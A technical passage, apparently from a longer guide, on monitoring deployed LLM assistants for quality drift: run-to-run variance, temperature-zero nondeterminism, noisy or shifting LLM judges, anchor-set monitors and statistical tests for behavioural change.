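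Weekly cycles have a similar effect. Suppose more customers bring disputes at weekends, so the healthy average is 0.77 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0.812 on weekdays. The overall mean is still 0.80, but a typical weekend adds 0.04 to the CUSUM, more than a third of the way to an alarm. Some of the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use allow the mean to vary over time, but they track only the average since monitoring began, which would start low if the first day was a Saturday. The simplest solution is to compare Saturdays with Saturdays, but thirty baseline days contain only four or five Saturdays, or about 200 scores, so the baseline is thin again. A fixed probe set avoids cycles in customers' requests.

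Watching more measurements produces more false alarms. If the shop charts the mean, variance and judge agreement for ten types of request, it has thirty charts. If the charts are independent and each has an average run length of 740 days, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 25 days. For thirty e-processes, the shop could raise the alarm level from 20 to 600, which would keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% but roughly double the detection delay.

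The shop could also combine the measurements by averaging their monitors, since Shin and colleagues prove that the average keeps the same guarantee. A fault that affects many types of request at once will raise the average quickly, and the shop can then check the separate capitals to see which measurements moved.

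## Repeat-run experiments: how much scores vary when nothing has changed

The shop's alarm levels depend on how much its scores vary on healthy days, and so far those figures have been invented. Researchers can measure this variation directly by running the same system several times on the same inputs, with the same settings, and seeing how far the scores spread. A monitor whose alarm level lies inside that spread will keep raising false alarms.

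Suppose a fixed probe set has n inputs, and w is the variance in score between runs of the same input, averaged over all the inputs. If the inputs' scores vary independently, the average score over the set has a standard deviation of √(w ÷ n) from one run to the next.

### A steady total made of unsteady parts

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding assistants on 16 realistic programming jobs. A language model plays the user twice for each job, once neutrally and once rudely, so each run consists of 32 conversations. A judge scores every conversation on five qualities, and automatic checks, such as whether the code passes its tests, give a sixth score. The overall index, from 0 to 100, is the plain average of the six.

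Across five runs of the same setup, using GLM-5.1 on self-hosted servers, the index averaged 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94. GLM-5.1 was chosen because a middling model was expected to be inconsistent enough to expose any variation.

The individual results were much less stable than the index. Of the 32 conversations, 15 passed the automatic checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Based on the published counts, any two runs of this unchanged system differed on about eight verdicts. The index hardly moved because each verdict is worth only about half a point, and new passes tended to offset new failures. An operator who investigated every conversation that passed in one run and failed in the next would have about four failures to check each time, all caused by random variation.

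The automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index. The judge's score for avoidable mistakes, such as loops and missing tests, accounted for 18.1%, and its score for the end result for 16.2%. Automatic checks follow fixed rules, so their share can't come from judge noise. Some of it may come from the simulated user rather than the coding assistant, because the simulated user is also a language model and can say different things in each run.

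Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the index is normally distributed, the 95% interval around 0.94 is about 0.6 to 2.7. The changed verdicts suggest the true value may be slightly higher. If conversations vary independently, the automatic checks alone would give the index a standard deviation of about 1.05. Even if the true value is 0.94, two single runs of the same system would often differ by a point or two, so a gap of less than about 2.7 points between two versions is weak evidence of a change.

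### Tasks that pass only some of the time

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete 87 tasks five times each. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs that scripts score from 0 to 1. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between runs accounted for about 22% of the total variance. Rerunning the scripts on the same saved output always gave the same result, so the variation between runs came from the agent's work.

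Most of that variation came from a minority of tasks. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its five runs. For tasks that moved between the benchmark's three bands (fail, partial and pass), the figure was 0.350. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. It passed the other 12 in about two out of five runs on average.

An operator can use this kind of record to decide which failures deserve attention, since a failure on a task that has always passed is stronger evidence of a change than one on a task that passes half the time. But five runs are a short record, and a task with a true pass rate of 80% has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five.

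The same data show how selecting tasks by their results can bias a baseline. On tasks where the repeats disagreed with one another, they scored 0.31 lower on average than the original run if it had passed, and about 0.48 higher if it had failed. Over all tasks the changes nearly cancelled out, because the agent hadn't changed. But if a team builds its probe set only from tasks the system has just passed, it keeps the lucky passes and discards the unlucky failures, so scores will fall on the next run even if the system hasn't changed.

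Mustahsan and colleagues did far more repeats, running each question 64 times. One of their tests was GAIA, whose questions require reasoning, web searches and other tools. Its third level is the hardest. The table shows estimates, based on all three studies, of how much a single run's average score would vary.

| System and test | Inputs | Pass rate | Variance between runs | Standard deviation of one run's average |
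|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search, GAIA level 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.044 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 3 | 26 | 44.2% | 0.094 | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 with search, GAIA level 1 | 53 | 62.3% | 0.054 | 3.2 points |
| GLM-5.1, automatic checks in AgentLens | 32 | 72.5% | 0.128 | 6.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 87 | 19.3% | 0.040 | 2.1 points |

With a few dozen tasks, a pass rate can easily move by five points between runs of an unchanged agent. Larger test sets reduce this variation but don't eliminate it. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The pass rate differed by up to 6.0 points depending on the run selected.

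On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o's variance between runs was less than half of GPT-5's because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Its intraclass correlation was also lower, at 0.304 against 0.629, which suggests that it was the less consistent of the two. When a system improves from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding, its scores usually vary more between runs, so an operator who keeps the old alarm threshold will get more false alarms.

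Some of the variation in these GAIA figures may also come from inconsistent marking by the judge, a language model called o4-mini. Mustahsan and colleagues expected the judge to add very little variation but didn't test its consistency.

### Tool order is steadier than tool arguments

Operators can compare the steps an agent takes in each run as well as its scores. Yagubyan (2026) compared agents' steps in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. Six models attempted each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a colleague's address and sending an email, ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the model.

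Yagubyan measured two kinds of similarity between pairs of runs. The first compares tool order: it counts the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. The second is the share of arguments, the details the model fills in when it calls a tool, that the two runs have in common. Similarity averaged 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so a test that requires identical wording will nearly always fail.

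The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 comes partly from how the measures are defined. If two runs call different tools at the same step, their arguments usually don't match either, so a change of tool lowers both scores. The argument measure also counts "Alice" and "alice" as different, even when the tool treats them as the same.

Argument consistency depended more on how clear the request was than on which model was used. It was 0.52 for vague tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 for tasks with clear instructions. A shop's assistant could therefore become more erratic if customers start writing vaguer messages, even if the assistant itself hasn't changed.

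Yagubyan also found that agents completed 90.2% of tasks correctly where tool order was steady, compared with 61.2% where it wasn't. Argument consistency had no clear relationship with success. He recommends comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run and treating a difference as a warning, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared within those two calls.

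Using variation in tool order to detect failures is attractive because it needs no judge and no human labels. But the evidence compares different combinations of model and task, so it doesn't show that, on a given task, the runs that depart from the usual order are the ones that fail. Hard or vague tasks may produce both more varied tool orders and more failures. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models.

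### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Repeated runs often differ even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model choose the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word) every time.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds an enormous number of values for each word.

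Graphics chips do many calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that this is not the main cause of variation between identical runs, though people used to blame it. The AI lab repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result every time.

Repeat runs vary mainly because the server is also handling other people's requests. It processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy it is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. This usually changes only the last digit and doesn't affect the output. But if two candidate words are almost equally likely,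 it can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The model then writes a different word, and everything after it can differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports one test in which 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS has since built this approach into SGLang, its software for running language models. A company that runs its own model can use it, but one that rents a model generally depends on its supplier's choice.

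These tiny differences can affect scores as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the contest's 30 questions. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation was almost zero. Reasoning models write long answers, so there are many points at which a near-tie can change what they write next.

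A customer of a hosted model could count all 12 combinations as "nothing has changed", because the supplier may move requests between machines without notice. The shop may also underestimate how much replies vary if it sends its probe set at four in the morning, when servers are quiet and batch sizes may vary less than they do when its customers write in the afternoon.

### Judges that rescore the same output

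A judge is a language model too, so its scores for one stored output also vary from run to run.

Lowering a judge's temperature usually makes its verdicts and scores more consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at zero. GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At zero, it still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of 29 questions, and its verdicts on one of those were evenly split. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rescored 30 responses five times each. The average standard deviation of its scores was 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three settings.

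*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 essay-marking judges and found that a temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation in their repeated scores. Lowering the temperature to zero changed their average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. An operator can therefore easily remove much of a judge's noise without shifting the baseline much, but should still rescore some old replies to check for a shift.

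The criteria affect how much scores vary at least as much as the temperature does. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, had Claude Sonnet 4 score 59 records of agents' work five times, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores had an average standard deviation of 0.053 for efficiency and 0.171 for the quality of the agent's plan. At the shop, judge noise with a standard deviation of 0.171 would alone give the average score of 50 replies a standard error of 0.024, more than the 0.021 the shop gets from all sources together.

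Jia and colleagues then used a program to rewrite the plan-quality criteria in more detail, and the figure fell to 0.078. Krippendorff's alpha between the repeated runs rose from 0.628 to 0.814, so the judge was still distinguishing between good and bad plans rather than giving them all the same score.

How much scores vary also depends on the format of the answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a judge marked structured questions almost identically from run to run, even at higher temperatures. But when it marked essays out of 20 at temperature zero, only about 10% of them received the same mark in every run. The longer scale may explain part of the difference, because it leaves more room for small disagreements.

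Some judges are very consistent even at temperature 1. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) measured agreement between repeated calls to the same models with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts, and found values from 0.886 to 0.969. Agreement with human raters was much lower, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75. Repeating a call and taking the majority verdict barely helped, because the judge made the same mistakes each time.

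A monitor can still work if its judge has a steady bias, but the physics essays are a worse case. The judge ranked the essays fairly consistently from run to run, but on every run its ranking had little or no correlation with the human one. Such a judge's scores could stay stable for months without measuring quality.

### How far a measured spread can be trusted

Measuring ordinary variation once may not be enough. Sediqin and colleagues ran two campaigns with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same configuration. In the first, 25.3% of the 87 tasks changed band between runs. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, 23 (46.0%) changed band, compared with about 13 expected from the first campaign's rates.

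Sediqin and colleagues point out that a verdict based on five runs is itself a sample, and that the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. Still, by a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The increase was concentrated in tasks that the agent had originally failed, where the share that varied rose from 22% to 56%. Among tasks it had originally passed, the share was a third in each campaign. The model's servers or the test environment may have differed between the campaigns, but nobody has identified a cause.

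An operator should spread repeated runs over different hours and several days. Five runs in one afternoon share a model version and perhaps a similar server load, so their scores can vary less than those from runs a month apart.

The spread may also change with the supplier or the model version. GLM-5.1 scored 60.6 on the AgentLens index when Podivilov and colleagues ran it through the OpenRouter service, nearly seven points below its average on their own servers. That score was probably from a single run, but the gap is several times the standard deviation they measured. Newer models aren't reliably steadier. Results varied on 22% of the tasks from Agents' Last Exam with Claude Opus 5 and on 38% with Opus 5.5, but on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the newer model varied less.

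Repeated runs also understate how much live scores vary. On a fixed set of 50 questions, the shop's run-to-run variance and judge noise would give the daily mean a standard error of 0.013, compared with 0.021 on live replies. If the shop set its three-sigma limit from the repeated runs and applied it to live traffic, it would get a false alarm about every five weeks instead of every two years.

Experiments can also leave out failures that customers see. Sediqin and colleagues wanted to measure the agent alone, so they excluded runs that failed because credit ran out or the test environment was down. In deployment, a customer still gets no answer when the server is down. Limits for live scores therefore have to be set from live scores, and repeated runs can then show how much of the variation comes from the assistant itself.

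## Injected-change experiments: finding a known change and naming its cause

Repeated runs of an unchanged system show how often a monitor would raise a false alarm, but not whether it would detect a real fault. To test that, researchers deliberately make a change at a known time and run the monitor many times. They can then measure how many changes it detects, how long detection takes, and how many alarms it raises before the change. If the monitor also names a cause, they can check whether it's correct.

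Li used this design to test a monitor meant to distinguish a decline in the system from a change in the judge. The monitor runs two e-processes (the betting method described earlier), one on live replies and one on a fixed set of old replies.

### Two alarms and an anchor set

The first e-process, the system monitor, looks for a fall in quality. A cheap judge scores every live reply, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random 30% of them. The monitor combines their scores as in prediction-powered monitoring, except that the stronger judge replaces human staff. It places a separate bet on each combination of topic and criterion, such as the helpfulness of replies about creative writing. It ignores rises in quality and falls smaller than 0.05.

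The second e-process, the anchor monitor, checks the strong judge. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside an anchor set of 200 outputs with human scores. After every fifth live reply, the strong judge rescores one anchor picked at random, and the monitor calculates:

rescaled gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) ÷ 2

If a person gave an anchor 0.75 and the judge now gives it 0.50, the rescaled gap is 0.375, where 0.5 means they agree. The baseline is the average gap over all the anchors before monitoring starts, so a judge that has always been a little generous doesn't cause an alarm. For each criterion, the monitor places one bet that the gap has fallen (a harsher judge) and another that it has risen. Five criteria make ten bets, so for a false alarm rate of 10%, the capital behind one of them has to reach 100 before the monitor raises an alarm.

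The human scores never change, so they shift the baseline gap and the current gap by the same amount. The average difference between the two gaps therefore depends only on the judge. An operator without human labels could compare the judge's new and old scores for the same outputs, and would probably get a less noisy test. Human labels are useful after an alarm, because they show whether the judge's scores have moved closer to the human scores or further away.

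A fault in the assistant can't change the anchors' scores, because the anchors are the same 200 old replies each time. A harsher judge lowers the scores of both the anchors and the live replies. An anchor alarm is therefore evidence that the judge has changed, whereas a system alarm could come from a change in either the assistant or the judge.

Li turns the two alarms into a verdict using a guard window, W, which is the number of live replies that the operator waits after a system alarm before accepting it:

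| System monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or within W replies afterwards | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm within W replies | System |

### The changes that Li injected

The experiments use two public datasets with human ratings: 1,498 assistant replies from HelpSteer2, rated on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR, rated on four. Each run is a stream of 1,200 items, with any change introduced at item 300. In some runs only the system changed, in some only the judge, in some both, and in some neither. Li repeated every condition with 60 random seeds.

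To make the system worse, Li drew the replies on one topic from a pool that the strong judge had scored low and the cheap judge high. For the milder fault on HelpSteer2, this pool contained only 21 replies. The streams are therefore semi-synthetic, with real replies and scores but an artificial decline. Because the strong judge had already scored every bad reply low, these experiments do not cover faults that it overlooks.

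One judge change was artificial and lowered scores by 0.25, with some added noise. The other two were real. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed but received a stricter prompt to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

### Why slow anchors lead to the wrong verdict

When a judge becomes harsher, its scores for live replies fall, which the system monitor can mistake for a decline in the system. The verdict is right only if the anchor monitor raises its alarm first, or no more than W replies later. In Li's main setup, the strong judge scores about 30 live replies and 20 anchors for every 100 incoming replies. If it rescored one anchor every 20 replies instead, it would score only five anchors per 100 replies, and the system monitor would usually raise its alarm first.

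The table shows the runs in which only the judge changed, using the artificial shift and a guard window of 50.

| Dataset | Anchors | Verdict "judge" | Verdict "system" | Median delay of anchor alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 200, one every 5 replies | 60 of 60 | 0 | 120 replies |
| HelpSteer2 | 50, one every 20 replies | 12 of 60 | 48 | 420 replies |
| TL;DR | 200, one every 5 replies | 55 of 60 | 5 | 140 replies |
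| TL;DR | 50, one every 20 replies | 2 of 60 | 58 | 440 replies |

With slow anchors, the monitor nearly always detected that something had changed but usually attributed it to the wrong cause. A team acting on those attributions would have rolled back a healthy assistant.

These comparisons changed the number of anchors and the rescoring rate together, but the rate probably matters more. The monitor draws one anchor at a time, so a larger set doesn't provide more scores. A separate test used the stricter prompt and 200 anchors throughout. Rescoring an anchor every five replies instead of every twenty cut the anchor monitor's median delay from 830 replies to 430 on HelpSteer2, and from 640 to 202 on TL;DR.

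A system monitor that detects changes sooner can produce more wrong verdicts. On HelpSteer2, when Li raised the share of live replies scored by the strong judge from 10% to 30%, wrong verdicts rose from 7% to 33%, because the system monitor detected the harsher judge sooner. A team that scores more live replies should therefore also rescore its anchors more often.

### The stricter prompt

The stricter prompt is the best test of the monitor, because it was a real change and lowered scores enough to trigger the system monitor. Each dataset had 120 runs, 60 in which only the judge changed and 60 in which the system changed too. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in every run.

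| Guard window | Correct on HelpSteer2 | Correct on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 replies | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 replies | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 replies | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The results were better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered scores more there, by up to 0.23 compared with 0.15, so the anchor alarm came sooner. (The paper's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its table has 120 runs.)

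In half of the runs, the judge had changed and the system had also got worse, but the scoring counts only "judge" as correct. This is generous, because the operator can't tell from a "judge" verdict that the system has got worse. Li accepts this limitation and treats a judge alarm as a reason to distrust the system monitor until the operator has set a new baseline. The scoring is also harsh, because "system" was at least partly right in these runs, which produced seven of the ten errors on HelpSteer2. When only the judge had changed, the verdict was right in 57 of 60 runs.

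A wide guard window delays the verdict, and these counts don't reflect that delay. On HelpSteer2, when the system monitor detected a real system fault, it took a median of about 585 replies to do so. With a guard window of 300, the operator would wait for 300 more replies before accepting the verdict. At 50 replies a day, the full wait of about 885 replies would take nearly 18 days.

### The swap to Gemini 3.5 Flash

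Li calls the second real change a "silent version bump", but describes Flash in an appendix as a smaller model. Flash and Pro are different Gemini tiers, and a supplier is unlikely to swap one for the other without notice. The swap shows that the monitor can detect a modest change in a judge, but it may not resemble an ordinary update.

The anchor monitor detected the swap in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with median delays of 498 and 555 replies. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 replies, it detected the swap in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

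The figure of 60 out of 60 is probably slightly too high. Another table in the paper gives the detection rate for the same test as 97%, or 58 of 60. That table seems to leave out alarms that came before the change, so two of the 60 were probably false alarms.

No run attributed the swap to the system, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Flash gave higher scores than Pro on nearly every criterion and the system monitor detects only falls in scores. As Li acknowledges, a more lenient judge can't trigger the monitor. Such a judge could, however, hide a real decline by raising the scores of bad replies.

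### A rolling z-test raises false alarms on most unchanged streams

Li also ran two older kinds of monitor on the same anchor scores. One was a rolling z-test with a 5% significance level, repeated after every anchor. The other was Page-Hinkley, with an alarm level set from 60 streams in which nothing changed. In each cell, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second is for TL;DR.

| Monitor | False alarms on unchanged streams | Swap to Flash detected | Stricter prompt detected |
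|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

A false alarm rate of 75% on unchanged streams of only 240 anchor scores would make the z-test useless for continuous monitoring. On HelpSteer2, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. It detected the change in every other run, and much faster than the e-process, with a median delay of 130 replies for the swap to Flash, compared with 498. Its alarm level is far too low for repeated testing, and a stricter level might make it more competitive.

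Page-Hinkley's poor results on the swap to Flash also depend partly on its settings, because a large allowance makes any cumulative method slow to detect small shifts. Li calls the rolling z-test the industry default but cites no evidence of how many operators use it.

### Faults that the system monitor missed

The monitor was better at checking the judge than at checking the system. When only the system got worse, the verdict was "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. The verdict was "judge" in two runs on each dataset, and there was no alarm in the rest.

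These figures come from one topic and criterion per dataset, and detection varies widely with that choice. Li injected a system fault in 20 runs for each of 28 combinations of topic and criterion on HelpSteer2. The monitor detected at least 80% of the faults in most combinations that involved correctness or coherence, but it detected no faults in ten combinations, including all those for mathematics. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has no fault.

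The main setup costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every reply. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the 30% sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. Widening the guard window to 300 produced the best verdicts but raises the cost on HelpSteer2 to 0.68 to 0.71. These figures exclude the human labels. A cheaper setup costs 0.21 but misses most system faults.

### What the guarantee covers

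Ville's inequality limits false alarms from the anchor monitor, so when only the system has changed, the verdict is "judge" at most 10% of the time. In the paper's conclusion, Li claims the same limit for the opposite mistake, in which a changed judge produces the verdict "system", but the mathematics provides no such limit. That mistake happens whenever the system monitor raises an alarm more than W replies before the anchor monitor, and with slow anchors it happened in 58 of 60 runs.

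The limit of 10% also requires an exact baseline, which Li has because the experiments replay stored scores. Each judge scored each item once, and every later "rescoring" of an anchor looked up that score. A live judge can score the same output differently each time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had judges score a set of research proposals twice with nothing changed. For most judges, the rank correlation between the two passes was only 0.68 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

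Independent noise of this kind is manageable. If noise gives each score from the shop's judge a standard deviation of 0.06, one pass over 200 anchors gives a baseline that is off by about 0.004, much less than the 0.03 to 0.07 by which most scores rose after the swap to Flash. Even a small baseline error will eventually make an e-process raise a false alarm, but the operator can delay that by averaging several passes. A judge whose scores vary from day to day as its supplier moves requests between servers would be harder to handle, and replayed scores can't show how the monitor would perform with one.

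Because the 60 runs replay random draws from the same stored scores, they measure how reliably the monitor detects one particular swap and one particular prompt, not judge changes in general. The paper is a single-author preprint, and an operator would want to see the method work on several real updates before relying on it.

### Judge updates that a mean can't describe

Zhang and Yang tested updates within a model family, which is closer to what a supplier might do without notice. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score 348 machine-learning research proposals, 48 of which served as anchors. They later added a pair of OpenAI models. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations.

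| Judge update | Change on anchors | Change on other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 harsher | 0.11 harsher |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 harsher | 0.73 harsher |

Newer judges weren't consistently harsher. The anchors showed the right direction of change each time, but they overstated its size for Gemma and understated it for GPT, so subtracting the anchor shift from live scores would have overcorrected for Gemma and undercorrected for GPT. The anchors included proposals chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, which made them unrepresentative of the rest. A random sample of past outputs would probably work better.

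The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations harsher than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. On an anchor set with the right mix of weak and strong outputs, these changes would cancel out, and a monitor of the average gap would miss them even if it measured the gap accurately.

Mistral's update was worse. The new version still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, but it gave 93% of them the same score. The change might well have been detected by Li's anchor monitor, because the average score also moved, but would have looked like leniency. Correcting the average cannot restore the lost distinctions between proposals. Almost any assistant scored by this judge would look very steady on a chart of score variance.

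Zhang and Yang therefore suggest about 200 trial calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use, with three checks in order:

1. If more than half of the scores share one value, or the judge barely separates good outputs from flawed ones, don't use it.
2. If it ranks outputs differently from the old judge by more than repeated runs of either version would explain, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
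3. If only the average has moved, recalibrate.

The thresholds were chosen after most of the data had been seen, so the procedure needs further testing. For the GPT update, it recommended recalibration, which reduced the share of proposals that one version passed and the other failed from 33% to 19%. The anchors also have to come from the operator's own task, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code reviews.

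### A larger change between versions

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had different versions of Claude Opus score the same conference submissions from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 means accept. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. In smaller samples, rerunning the same version switched only one paper between accept and reject, and no change to the prompt moved either version's acceptance rate by more than 25 points.

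The pass mark makes this shift look larger than it is. Nearly every rating in the study was a 2 or a 3, so a fall of 52 percentage points in acceptance lowers the average rating by about half a point, or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still more than twice the largest shift from Li's swap to Flash, and similar to the effect of the stricter prompt on helpfulness. The two versions are also four releases and seven months apart. Acceptance changed unevenly between consecutive Opus releases and once rose, from 46% to 54%.

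Guo also tested whether the change came from how the versions wrote critiques or from how they turned critiques into ratings. Guo removed the ratings from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the critiques alone. Switching from the older version's critiques to the newer version's lowered acceptance by 35 points on average. In a standardised format, the newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version's. A third model checked the listed weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's.

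The newer judge was therefore harsher largely because it found more to criticise, and most of its criticisms seem to have been fair. An operator in this situation may prefer to keep the new version and reset the baseline. Human scores don't show which version has the better standard, because they fell between the two. On an earlier sample, human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for Opus 4.6 and 12% for Opus 5.5.

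### Changing only the judge's prompt

The operator can also change the judge unintentionally by editing its prompt. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (ICLR 2026 workshop), Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third.

With the first prompt, the judge marked all eight outputs as missing the required three-part structure, and with the other two prompts it marked none. An ordinary program could check for three sections and give the same answer every time. Operators should use a program for criteria like this and use the judge only for criteria that a program can't check.

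The judge prompt also affects the paper's other main result. Zhu made the instructions about structure less explicit, and the number of outputs that broke the format rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48 under the first judge prompt. Eight of those 34 failures appear to be the ones that disappeared under the later judge prompts. The less explicit instructions may still have done harm, but how much depends on the judge prompt. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps in score are, and a scale on which a missing section can reduce the score to zero will exaggerate them. Zhu's advice to keep the judge prompt at one version and never average scores from different versions is still sensible.

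*MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that stores the judge's identity with each run's average score, median score and alert rate. This record would show a switch from one named judge to another but not new weights under the same name, so an operator still needs anchors.

### Comparing the old and new assistant with one judge

Anchors hold the outputs fixed to detect a change in the judge. To detect a change in the system, the operator can hold the inputs and the judge fixed instead. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send each prompt to both the original model and the current one, score both replies from 0 to 1 with the same scorer, and place a bet:

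new capital = old capital × (1 + φ(original model's score) − φ(current model's score)) ÷ e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. After every batch, it learns to give higher numbers to scores typical of the original model and lower numbers to those typical of the current one. If φ gives 0.2 for the original model's score and −0.1 for the current model's, and ε is 0, the capital grows by 30%. If the models are the same, the two terms cancel on average. As in the earlier example, the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20.

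The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference between the two models that the operator is willing to ignore. This difference is the largest gap that φ can produce between the models' average values. If the true difference is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε) ÷ e^ε, which is never more than 1, so the capital doesn't grow on average.

The network can detect differences that don't appear in the mean or variance. Richter and colleagues give an example in which scores below zero are unsafe. A normal distribution with a mean and variance of 1 has about 16% of its scores below zero, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance has none. An operator who charted only the mean and variance could not tell the two apart.

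The researchers created known changes by fine-tuning three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers and saving ten versions of each during training. An automatic classifier scored the replies for toxicity. With Llama 3, the test detected nearly 80% of even the smallest changes within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only a few hundred prompts to detect larger ones. When nothing had changed, false alarms stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. Random noise in the toxicity scores slowed detection but didn't lower the final detection rate.

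Richter and colleagues also repeated a standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, after every batch. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models and in none for the third, while their own test stayed at or below 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, the difference is one or two runs. Repeated testing inflated the false-alarm rate far less here than in Li's z-test, possibly because each new test included all the earlier data. A rolling window drops old scores, which creates more opportunities for an extreme result to occur by chance.

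The choice of tolerance can decide whether the test detects a change. In a translation test, the researchers set the tolerance, ε, to how much Llama 3 changed when they added examples to the prompt. This change was small for the 8B model, and the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. The change was large for the 70B model, and the test raised no alarm in 600 prompts, even though the larger Aya model's average translation score was 55% higher than Llama's score without examples. A team that bases its tolerance on the effect of a harmless-looking prompt edit should first check how large that effect is.

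The shop could use this test in the comparison from the worked diagnosis, where today's judge scores both the old replies and today's replies to the same requests. If the assistant hasn't changed, the two sets of scores have the same distribution whichever judge scores them, so a harsher judge can't cause an alarm. Replaying requests also lets the shop test more than the 50 replies a day it gets from live traffic. But if the assistant has changed, a new judge might miss a decline that the old one would have detected.

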